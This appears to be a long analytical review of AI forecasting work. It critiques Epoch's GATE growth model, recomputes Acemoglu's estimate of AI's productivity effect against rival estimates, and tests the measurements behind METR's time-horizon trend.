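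Interest rates are another sign that investors doubt the premise. GATE doesn't calculate them, which the paper lists as a limitation because market prices could help to test the model early. But by a standard formula, the planner's preferences imply an interest rate equal to the discount rate plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. If people were confident that consumption would grow by 20% a year, they would demand a return of 5% + 1.45 × 20%, or 34% a year above inflation, to save, which is far higher than actual rates.

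A third possible explanation is that the model's planner has foresight and freedom that real companies lack. It can reallocate the whole world's spending at the start of 2025 without being bound by existing plans or having to convince lenders. A real company that spends years ahead of its revenue can go bankrupt even if it is right about the technology. Epoch warns in its documentation that investment near the start of a run can differ a lot from today's, because the model calculates the best allocation and isn't designed to reproduce the current one.

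Potlogea and Ho admit that they can't identify the main cause. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm AI might do. That inference is weak, because a 65-fold gap between modeled and actual investment could mean either that investors are mistaken or that the model leaves out something they know. The gap does undermine the dates in the default run, since growth of 23% in 2027 depended on spending that never happened.

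### Adding obstacles

The default run already includes steep costs for expanding compute. Potlogea and Ho then added three more obstacles at once: the wedge, the planner's doubts, and a rule that nobody can move to a new task when AI takes over their old one. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak. It passed 30% only around full automation. They also tried much stronger bottlenecks between tasks, but growth usually still accelerated greatly within five years.

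Growth in GATE still accelerates greatly with all three obstacles included, and usually with stronger bottlenecks too, but it takes longer to exceed 30%. Baumol effects, which sceptics often cite as a major constraint on growth, were weaker in the model than Potlogea and Ho had expected.

Growth at a given level of automation depends heavily on how fast the economy reaches that level. As automation rises from 10% to 30%, the ceiling on effective labour rises by a factor of 1.9 if people can change tasks. If capital keeps pace, that means growth of 24% a year over three years, but less than 7% a year over ten. The finding that growth exceeds 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks and the date of 2027 therefore both rely on the planner's enormous investment.

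The test of investors' doubts is also one-sided, because AI in these runs always goes on to automate every task, however pessimistic the planner is at first. A user can set a lower limit on automation, and Epoch reports that if the limit is high enough, the run looks much the same until automation reaches it. With a limit of 80%, the economy could still become many times larger, but effective labour could never exceed 59 times the human workforce, or 12 times if people couldn't change tasks. Growth would have to slow as the economy approached that ceiling.

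None of the three obstacles represents physical work. GATE assumes that software can replace a person at any task, including manual ones, though Epoch acknowledges that many tasks would require robots. Adding the cost of building those robots would be a harder test than any of the three obstacles, because the number of robots would have to grow as fast as the number of digital workers.

### Critics and later versions

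Few outsiders have published detailed criticism of GATE. Epoch thanks the economist Ben Golub and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for extensive reviews, but the fullest public discussion by economists is the podcast.

Benzell, who had commented on an early draft, thought Epoch had put too much work into modelling chips and too little into modelling how compute turns into automation. He and Fradkin called the automation curve arbitrary. They described it as S-shaped. It is actually a straight line on a logarithmic scale between two flat stretches, but their objection applies equally to that shape. Epoch has only weak evidence for where the line should start, and Epoch's documentation lists that setting among the most important in the model. Benzell was also puzzled by the assumption that AI could already do 10% of tasks. The paper explains that Epoch chose this figure mainly to make the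 model match the share of world output spent on compute.

Benzell's objection to how GATE treats substitution between tasks is harder to answer. The model uses one number, ρ, for how well any task can substitute for any other, so it treats trimming hedges and driving a bus as being related in the same way as washing hair and cutting it. Fradkin added that automating a task may do little for productivity. Software now transcribes their podcast, for example, but without it they would probably not publish transcripts. Macroeconomists often simplify by using a single number, as he conceded. The simplification matters more in GATE because the forecast depends on which tasks remain unautomated and how important they are to the economy.

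Some AI researchers have the opposite complaint, that GATE is too conservative. It leaves out all technological progress unrelated to chips and AI software. Research progress in GATE depends on the money spent, so AI speeds it up only by making the world richer. This is simpler than the description in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which says that GATE, like Davidson's model, divides AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. Potlogea and Ho say that for software to improve by several orders of magnitude in a year, the whole economy would have to grow by something like 1,000%. GATE therefore can't represent the software explosion that Davidson's later work is about.

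Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both sides as a reason to avoid extreme confidence. They define extreme confidence as giving less than a 1% or more than a 99% chance that growth above 30% a year is possible this century. One can reject both extremes without GATE, and omissions that bias its results in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out.

The paper lists more omissions, including shortages of training data, competition between companies, new kinds of work for people, and laws that reserve some jobs for humans. It also notes that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. The default run needs about 10³⁴ effective FLOP. Better software can contribute at most a factor of 10⁴, so the run needs at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP, well inside the range where Epoch expects these delays to cause problems.

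Anyone rebuilding the model also has to choose between conflicting descriptions. The paper sets φ for software at 0.32, but the documentation's figures imply 0.11. Once software has improved a hundredfold, the same research budget produces progress 2.6 times as fast with 0.11 as with 0.32. About a year after GATE's release, Epoch AI described it as having more than forty parameters, a clunky solution method and add-ons that can make it especially unstable.

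Epoch has mostly responded by narrowing its claims. It describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, recommends using them for their general patterns, and says they are not its own forecasts. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) still called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knew of, and listed calibrating it with real-world data as further work.

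## Recalculating Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by at most 0.66% over ten years. He gets this figure by multiplying four numbers, so his estimate is the easiest of the six to check and redo. Economists who put their own numbers into the same formula have found gains ten or more times as large. Other critics object to the formula itself because it omits some of the ways AI could matter most.

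### From cheaper tasks to a more productive economy

Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks that people or machines perform. GDP is the value of everything these tasks produce:

Y = Σ pᵢ × yᵢ

where yᵢ is the output of task i and pᵢ is its price. Suppose AI lets the same workers and machines produce slightly more of some tasks. Then

% change in Y = Σ (task i's share of GDP) × (% change in yᵢ)

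This seems to ignore a lot, since workers will move between tasks and prices will change. Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978, explains why these effects hardly matter when the change is small. In a competitive economy, people and machines already work where they are worth most, so moving a few of them elsewhere gains almost nothing. The amounts of labour and capital haven't changed either, which means the whole increase counts as TFP:

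TFP gain = share of GDP in the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If an economy spends $5 of every $100 on tasks that AI makes 14% cheaper, it saves 70 cents and becomes about 0.7% more productive.

The theorem is exact only for tiny changes, but Acemoglu's are small enough for it to be a good approximation. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the value he uses elsewhere in the paper, a full calculation gives 0.69% instead of 0.66%. The approximation is much less accurate for large savings, which affects one of the rival estimates.

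### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu's first input is the share of work that AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues had used GPT-4 to grade 19,265 job tasks by how much of each AI could do, allowing for software that developers might later build around language models. Acemoglu kept the tasks with a grade above 50% and weighted occupations by their wages, which gave 20% of GDP.

AI will be worth using for only some of this work. Svanberg and colleagues studied tasks that involve interpreting images and found that 23% of them would be cost-effective to automate. Acemoglu applied this figure to every kind of AI because he had no other source, and he acknowledges that this is a significant extrapolation.

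Acemoglu estimated a cost saving of 27% by averaging the results of two experiments. In one, people doing writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes finished 40% faster with ChatGPT. In the other, customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved problems about 14% faster. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because it tested a single narrow task that suited the AI unusually well. The saving applies only to labour, which makes up 53.5% of costs in the affected industries.

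0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

So AI affects 4.6% of GDP (the first two numbers) and makes it 14.4% cheaper (the last two).

Many accounts still quote an earlier figure. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the April 2024 draft, gives the total as 0.71%, compared with 0.66% in the final version. The labour share seems to explain the difference, because economists who worked from a draft cite a share of 0.57, and 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 is 0.0071. The final version, which was online by October 2024 and in print in 2025, also has some small errors. For example, it gives the yearly gain as 0.064%, although a tenth of 0.66% is 0.066%.

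Acemoglu then lowers the estimate, because both experiments tested work that AI can learn easily. He calls a task easy if anyone can see whether it succeeded and success depends on the action in a simple way, as with boiling an egg. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on many circumstances and AI has no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from. It therefore has to copy doctors and will tend to perform like an average one. Acemoglu classes 73% of the exposed work as easy, with the help of a statistical classifier. For the rest he assumes a labour saving of 7%, half of what the customer service study found, which lowers his overall estimate to 0.53%.

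Acemoglu says the 7% saving on hard tasks is a guess, but it has little effect on the total. If AI saved nothing on those tasks, the total would still be 0.48%.

GDP would rise more than TFP because companies would also invest more. Acemoglu estimates a GDP increase of 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade, or up to 1.56% with an investment boom.

Acemoglu calls the 0.66% an upper bound, partly because reorganising a business around new technology is slow and costly and few companies were investing in AI. That label is too strong, because some of his inputs are mid-range values and the formula covers only some of the effects he lists.

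### Rival values for the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, took over Acemoglu's formula and his draft's labour share, but changed the other three inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

That is 6.8% over ten years, or about 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure.

Their largest change, setting exposure at 60%, is also the least convincing. The figure comes from a study that graded the abilities each job needs instead of its tasks. As they note, it isn't a share of GDP, and two studies that did grade tasks found 18.5% and 19.9%. If exposure were 20% and their other inputs stayed the same, the gain would be 0.23 percentage points a year, which is a third of their estimate but still more than three times Acemoglu's.

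Acemoglu's critics have a better case on profitability. The 23% is the share of tasks worth automating at current costs, so applying it to the next ten years assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also calculated that if costs fell by 22% a year, as the cost of computing recently had, about half of the tasks would be worth automating after ten years. If costs halved every year, about 80% would be.

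Acemoglu knew of these scenarios, but replies that cheaper chips lower only part of the cost of automating a task, which also takes data and programmers. He considers even a 10% yearly cost decline aggressive, and says it would raise the share to 30% and the total TFP gain to about 0.9%. This is a fair reason to assume a yearly decline below 50%, but a poor reason to assume none. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that better algorithms alone make AI models about three times as efficient each year.

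Aghion and Bunel make a smaller change to the cost saving. They include the programming experiment and credit the customer service workers with a 25% gain, the level those workers reached after a few months with the assistant. With the lowest and highest values Aghion and Bunel consider plausible for every input, the estimated effect on productivity growth ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

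They also tried a method that needs no data on tasks. If AI does as much for productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 points a year, and if it matches the American computer boom around 2000, it will add 0.8. The economist Jonathan Haskel projected from past investment in software and research, and MS2Discovery reports his central estimate as up to one point a year of labour productivity (output per hour of work) in the United States. These comparisons are a useful check, but they assume that AI resembles earlier technologies, and much of the economists' disagreement is about whether it does.

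In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief combined gains on individual tasks with each industry's exposure and likely adoption, then used a model in which industries buy from one another. They estimated gains of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) raised the top of the labour productivity range to 1.3 points for countries such as the United States. The latest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 American industries and estimates TFP gains of up to 0.9 points a year.

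### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, applied Hulten's theorem to records of how people use its product. It had Claude estimate, from 100,000 conversations, how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut that by about 80%. Anthropic weighted the time savings by each occupation's wages and the time it spends on such tasks, and assumed no savings on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. Anthropic estimated that if the whole economy adopted the AI of 2025 over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and TFP by an extra 1.1%.

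Anthropic's estimate of 1.8% annual productivity growth over ten years is about 16 times Acemoglu's. The larger time saving per task accounts for more of the gap than the larger share of work affected. An 80% saving is a fivefold speed-up, which is 1.61 in natural logarithms, the scale Anthropic used. Ten years of 1.8% growth is about 0.18 on the same scale. Dividing 0.18 by 1.61 implies that the speed-up applies to roughly 11% of all work, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%.

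The 80% figure is probably too high. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends, and Anthropic notes that controlled experiments have mostly found savings of 14% to 56%, while some found that AI slowed people down. When Anthropic compared estimates of task length with recorded times, Claude's were only slightly worse than software developers'. But that test measured how well Claude estimates the length of a task, not how much time AI saves.

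The theorem is also less accurate for savings this large. When AI makes a task five times faster, that task soon becomes a small share of total costs, and the work that AI hasn't sped up matters more. With Acemoglu's elasticity of 0.5, the same inputs would raise labour productivity by about 1.3% a year instead of 1.8%. Anthropic warns that the slower tasks could become bottlenecks, but its headline figure doesn't account for them.

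The other generous assumption is universal adoption. If businesses found AI worth using for only 23% of this work, as Acemoglu assumes, the TFP gain would drop from 1.1 to about 0.25 percentage points a year. Anthropic describes the calculation as an exercise rather than a prediction, since it also leaves out any improvement in AI after 2025.

In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) published measurements from November 2025, and this time it checked how often Claude succeeded. The success rate fell as tasks became more complex. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* puts the resulting cut in the productivity forecast at roughly half, but *Anthropic Economic Index*, a set of notes on the report, gives new figures of 1.0% to 1.2% a year for labour productivity, a cut of 33% to 44%. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) gives Anthropic's full range as 0.7 to 1.8 points.

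### The estimates in a common unit

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page from Acemoglu's research centre, the MIT Stone Center, lets readers enter their own values into his formula. It compares his inputs with those of Aghion and Bunel and with three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute that covers the years to 2030.

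| Estimate | Work exposed to AI | Part of it AI takes on | Labour saving | Labour share | TFP gain, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.07 |
| Acemoglu, with hard tasks | 20% | 23% | 27% or 7% | 53.5% | 0.05 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | By industry | By industry | By industry | By industry | 0.25–0.6 |
| OECD authors, 2026 version | By industry | By industry | By industry | By industry | Up to 0.9 |
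| Anthropic, November 2025 | About 11% | All | About 80% | About 60% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | As above | All, less failures | As above | About 60% | About 0.6–0.7 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 2.10 |

The 11% for Anthropic comes from the rough calculation above. The TFP range for January 2026 assumes the same ratio of TFP to labour productivity as in November. Anthropic, like Korinek and colleagues, multiplies logarithms of the savings, so both get results higher than the product of the percentages shown.

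Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest, but the modest scenario from Anthropic's institute is less than twice as high. Most of the others fall between 0.25 and 1.1. These estimates aren't independent, because several use the same few experiments and exposure studies.

Acemoglu's estimate stays small however much AI saves per task. Even if AI did all the labour in the affected 4.6% of GDP at no cost, his formula would give a gain of 2.5% over ten years, or 0.25 percentage points a year. He says only a larger share of tasks would make a sizeable difference. In The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), he said AI would have to automate about 40% of a typical worker's tasks to revive productivity in ageing countries. With his other inputs unchanged, 40% would give a gain of 5.8% over a decade, close to Aghion and Bunel's result.

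### Effects the formula leaves out

Even with better inputs, the estimate depends on which of AI's effects the formula counts. Acemoglu lists four ways for AI to raise productivity: it can take over tasks, help people with the tasks they keep, improve the machines that already do a task, and create new tasks. He counts only the first two. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts its criticism from this list.

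Acemoglu leaves out improvements to existing automation because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software took over. That is reasonable at the start of the decade, but by the end AI will have been doing some of its tasks for years and will have become better and cheaper at them. Jones and Tonetti argue that most of the benefit of automation comes from such improvements. A company switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains only as the machine keeps improving. The objection is correct in principle but adds little to Acemoglu's total by itself, because even free AI would raise it only to 2.5%.

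New tasks could add much more. Acemoglu agrees that they mattered greatly for electricity and the internet. He leaves them out because they are hard to measure, the AI industry is more interested in automation and in making money from personal data, and good new tasks may need new institutions and regulation. He adds that some new tasks will be harmful. In a deliberately speculative example based on social media, manipulative uses of AI raise GDP by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption.

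An effect can be hard to measure without being small. The claim about the industry is a real argument, but evidence from companies now points against it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that the gains from AI seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If so, a formula based on cost savings may miss most of the gains. However, the executives were describing their own companies, and demand that a company wins from a competitor adds nothing to the national total.

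Acemoglu also assumes that AI won't greatly speed up science within ten years. Aghion and Bunel leave out faster science too, so they suggest treating their estimate as a lower bound. They note that cheaper production raises growth only until everyone has adopted the technology, while a faster flow of ideas would raise it permanently. They don't know when ideas would start to flow faster, because an AI can propose millions of new materials but people still have to test them.

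This assumption now looks wrong. Carollo and colleagues think AI already seems to be speeding up research in general, and their examples include OpenAI's apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But a theorem doesn't raise productivity until someone makes something useful with it, and that could easily take longer than the rest of Acemoglu's decade. His productivity estimate may therefore turn out to be right even if he was wrong about science.

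Critics often say that Acemoglu assumes AI stays at its 2023 level. This is true of his estimate of cost savings, which comes from experiments with early models on short tasks. AI can now complete far longer tasks. The criticism is only partly true of his estimate of the share of tasks exposed to AI, which allows for future software. Acemoglu argues that progress will take AI into harder work, where it will save less.

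Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, but he cites research in which digital technology takes at least 20 years to pay off, so the ten-year total could be tiny even if the eventual effect is huge. Aghion and Bunel draw the opposite conclusion from similar history. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, and they count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, which puts AI's gains in the next few years. This result depends on the starting date, since counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

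Acemoglu says that he can't rule out AI quickly transforming the whole economy, but that he has seen no evidence of it and doesn't address it. In Davidson's model and GATE, automation feeds back into research and investment. Acemoglu leaves that feedback out, so his 0.66% estimate isn't evidence against either model. Korinek and colleagues show how much can depend on that feedback. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year.

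Few economists expect double-digit growth soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4–5% a year. Advanced economies now grow by around 2%, so even these sceptics expect AI to add 2–3 percentage points, roughly twenty times Acemoglu's estimate.

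Acemoglu's more recent arguments are about the kind of AI that companies are building. In posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, October 2026), he grants that current models have impressive capabilities but suggests that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". This continues a theme of his 2024 paper, where he argued that much bigger gains were possible if the industry concentrated on giving workers reliable information. His centre's web page still listed his original inputs in November 2026.

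### What the data of 2025 and 2026 show

American labour productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is slightly above the average of 1.8% since 2019 and equal to the average since 1947. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, so the annual rate averaged about 1.6% over the previous three quarters.

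Swings of this size hide an effect as small as the one Acemoglu estimates. His GDP figure of 1.16% over ten years amounts to about 0.12 points a year of labour productivity, and growth changed by two points between one quarter and the previous three. The data are slightly more useful for testing the high estimates. If AI had added 1.8 points in the latest year, everything else together would have added only 0.3, which would be unusually weak. If AI had added 0.4 to 0.9 points, the range in *Miracle or Myth?*, everything else would have added 1.2 to 1.7, which is ordinary. Anthropic's first estimate fits badly with these numbers unless most of the gains come late in the decade. They might, because the estimate assumes adoption that hasn't happened yet.

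Economists also disagree about how much of the recent productivity growth to credit to AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that labour productivity has been notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. But a few industries account for most of the rise, and differences in AI adoption explain little of it. Carollo and colleagues also think that AI's effect has been small so far and that the pickup mostly has causes that predate generative AI. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had also seen no effect in the national figures, but changed his mind in March 2026 after they were revised sharply upward. Those figures could be revised again, so the industry data are better evidence for now.

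Measures of adoption vary even more.

| Source | Who was asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* | People in the United States, August 2025 | 55% had used AI |
| Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* | American firms, end of 2025 | About 18% had adopted it |
| American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% of businesses used it |

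The gap between 18% and 69% probably reflects differences in the firms surveyed and in what counts as use. Either figure weakens one of Acemoglu's reasons for calling his estimate an upper bound. He had noted that fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019 and thought this unlikely to change quickly.

Acemoglu's formula uses the share of work that AI does, which none of these surveys measures. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow, with measured gains smaller than those executives perceive. According to TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026), executives who use AI do so for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and firms, most of which haven't seen a gain yet, expect it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That forecast is nearly 0.5 percentage points a year, about four times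 Acemoglu's figure and near the bottom of the OECD range.

The estimates will be easier to tell apart once the gains they predict have had time to accumulate. By 2034, AI would have raised TFP by less than 1% using Acemoglu's inputs, about 7% using Aghion and Bunel's, and about 11% according to Anthropic's first estimate. Economists would still have to agree on how productivity would have grown without AI to choose between the last two, and they can't yet agree on that for the years since 2022.

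## Testing the measurements behind the time horizon trend

The biological anchors model, the takeoff model and GATE all have to assume how much compute a given ability requires. METR's time horizon needs no such assumption, because METR tests AI models on tasks and times people on the same tasks. The AI Futures Project called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*) and extrapolated from it in its 2025 timelines model.

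As in the compute-based forecasts, an error in the growth rate changes the forecast far more than an error in the present level. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, calculate that if the horizon of OpenAI's model o1 were half as long as measured, AI would reach month-long tasks only 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long as measured, the delay would be 4.8 years. An error in METR's measurements therefore matters most if it differs between old and new models, because it then changes the estimated growth rate.

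### From test results to a doubling time

METR combined three suites of tasks, 170 in all, and used a program to grade each one.

| Suite | Tasks | Time people need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Open-ended engineering for machine learning research |

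METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the HCAST tasks. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. It counted every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, and an AI succeeded if it matched the average score people reached in about that time. METR ran each AI model roughly eight times on each task, using software that let it write and run code.

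For each model, METR fits a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task that takes people time *t*:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. Its predicted success rate was 80% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks.

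Finally, METR plotted each model's horizon against its release date. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The revised paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a doubling time of 207 days.

Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that time horizons were growing faster among models released since 2024. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. After METR updated its tasks in January 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

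### How long the tasks take people

About four people attempted each task, but only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR's staff estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. The share of tasks without usable human timings later rose, reaching 29% by 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results treating the human times as uncertain. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that half the people who try it fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

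A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the original pace. A 10% error in the doubling time would add five months to the time between one-hour and one-month tasks. Neither is large enough to support the view that the trend is off by decades.

METR may have given the hardest tasks to the strongest people. If so, its timings understate how long an ordinary professional would need for long tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reported. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias because METR hasn't published the necessary data.

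METR's testers also did not know the project behind each task. In a small experiment with five problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results and answers to common questions, therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. At the experiment's ratios, someone who knew the project well might need 7 to 24 minutes.

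### Joining short tasks to long ones

GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't do any of the HCAST tasks, so METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure those models. METR employees timed themselves on the SWAA tasks, and the timings exclude the time it takes to get to know a project. A minute of SWAA work may not be equivalent to a minute of HCAST work, and the models' success rates do jump at the boundary between the suites.

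This objection could affect the growth rate, because the early models' horizons depend on SWAA and the recent models' horizons depend mostly on HCAST. If the SWAA tasks should count as four times longer, there would be roughly eight doublings between 2019 and 2025 instead of ten, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to almost nine.

To check whether combining the task suites had created the growth, METR dropped SWAA and used only models from 2023 onwards. The doubling time was 191 days, slightly shorter than for the combined suites. So combining them didn't create the growth, although two years of data provide little evidence about the four years before them.

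The shortage of long tasks is even worse. The original suites had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) raised this to 31 in version 1.1, which has 228 tasks in total, and fixed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that an AI could exploit. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, a widely used open-source system, and remeasured 14 models, whose horizons changed somewhat.

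When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, even with the larger suite. Estimating a model's 50% horizon requires many tasks that the model fails, and by then the best models were failing too few.

### When a better model gets a shorter horizon

METR fits β separately for each model, which can produce a perverse result. This could happen, for example, if a suite contained only 15-minute and four-hour tasks, and a new model did better than an old one on the short tasks and equally well on the long ones.

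| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 80% | 95% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 12.6 hours | 6.2 hours |

The new model is at least as good as the old one at every task, but its estimated horizon is half as long. Its success rate falls more steeply as tasks lengthen from 15 minutes to four hours, and the fitted curve extends that steeper decline beyond the longest task. This problem arises when the horizon is much longer than most of the tasks, as it was for the best models of 2026.

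One remedy is to give all models the same slope, β, so that extra successes on short tasks can't make one model's curve steeper than the others'. Barry tried this in a research note for METR. Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicted held-out results better than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures.

Nguyen and Fithian then let difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes people, and their predictions improved again. In METR's data, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and its rivals had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth on METR's chart in those years represents little gain in ability.

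METR's horizons track Nguyen and Fithian's own estimates of overall ability almost exactly, because each model's horizon depends on its results across the whole task suite. Nguyen and Fithian's result therefore doesn't overturn the trend. But the two researchers see no reason why difficulty should rise steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. It could level off again or rise steeply.

Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. This is correct, but it matters less for predicting when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing month-long tasks. That forecast depends on the time horizon continuing to grow at a known pace, not on each doubling representing the same gain in ability.

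### Reliability above 50%

Few employers would accept a 50% chance that a job gets done. METR found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. It can't measure 99% horizons, because that would take many more tasks and even a few broken ones would spoil the result. METR expects the same growth rate at every level of reliability, since the doubling times at 50% and 80% are almost identical.

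Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an AI has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, as measured in human time, and one failure ruins the task. Its success rate then halves with each additional half-life, like the amount of a radioactive element. The 50% horizon is the half-life, and for any success rate p

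horizon at p = half-life × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

Ord judged that this fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. The table compares the two curves for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, with β set to 1 in METR's curve.

| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
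| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10% | 3.3 hours | 9 hours |
| 1% | 6.6 hours | 99 hours |

The two curves are roughly similar where success is likely but differ enormously where it is unlikely. On both curves, the 99% horizon is more than six doublings behind the 50% horizon, so it would reach a given task length about four years later if horizons double every seven months, or about two years later if they double every 3.6 months.

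Ord noticed that people's success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies, perhaps because people are better at correcting their mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but the figure should be about 0.4%, because his rule squares the chance of success each time a task's length doubles, and 12 hours is three doublings of 1.5. People therefore exceed the constant-rate prediction by much more than he reported.

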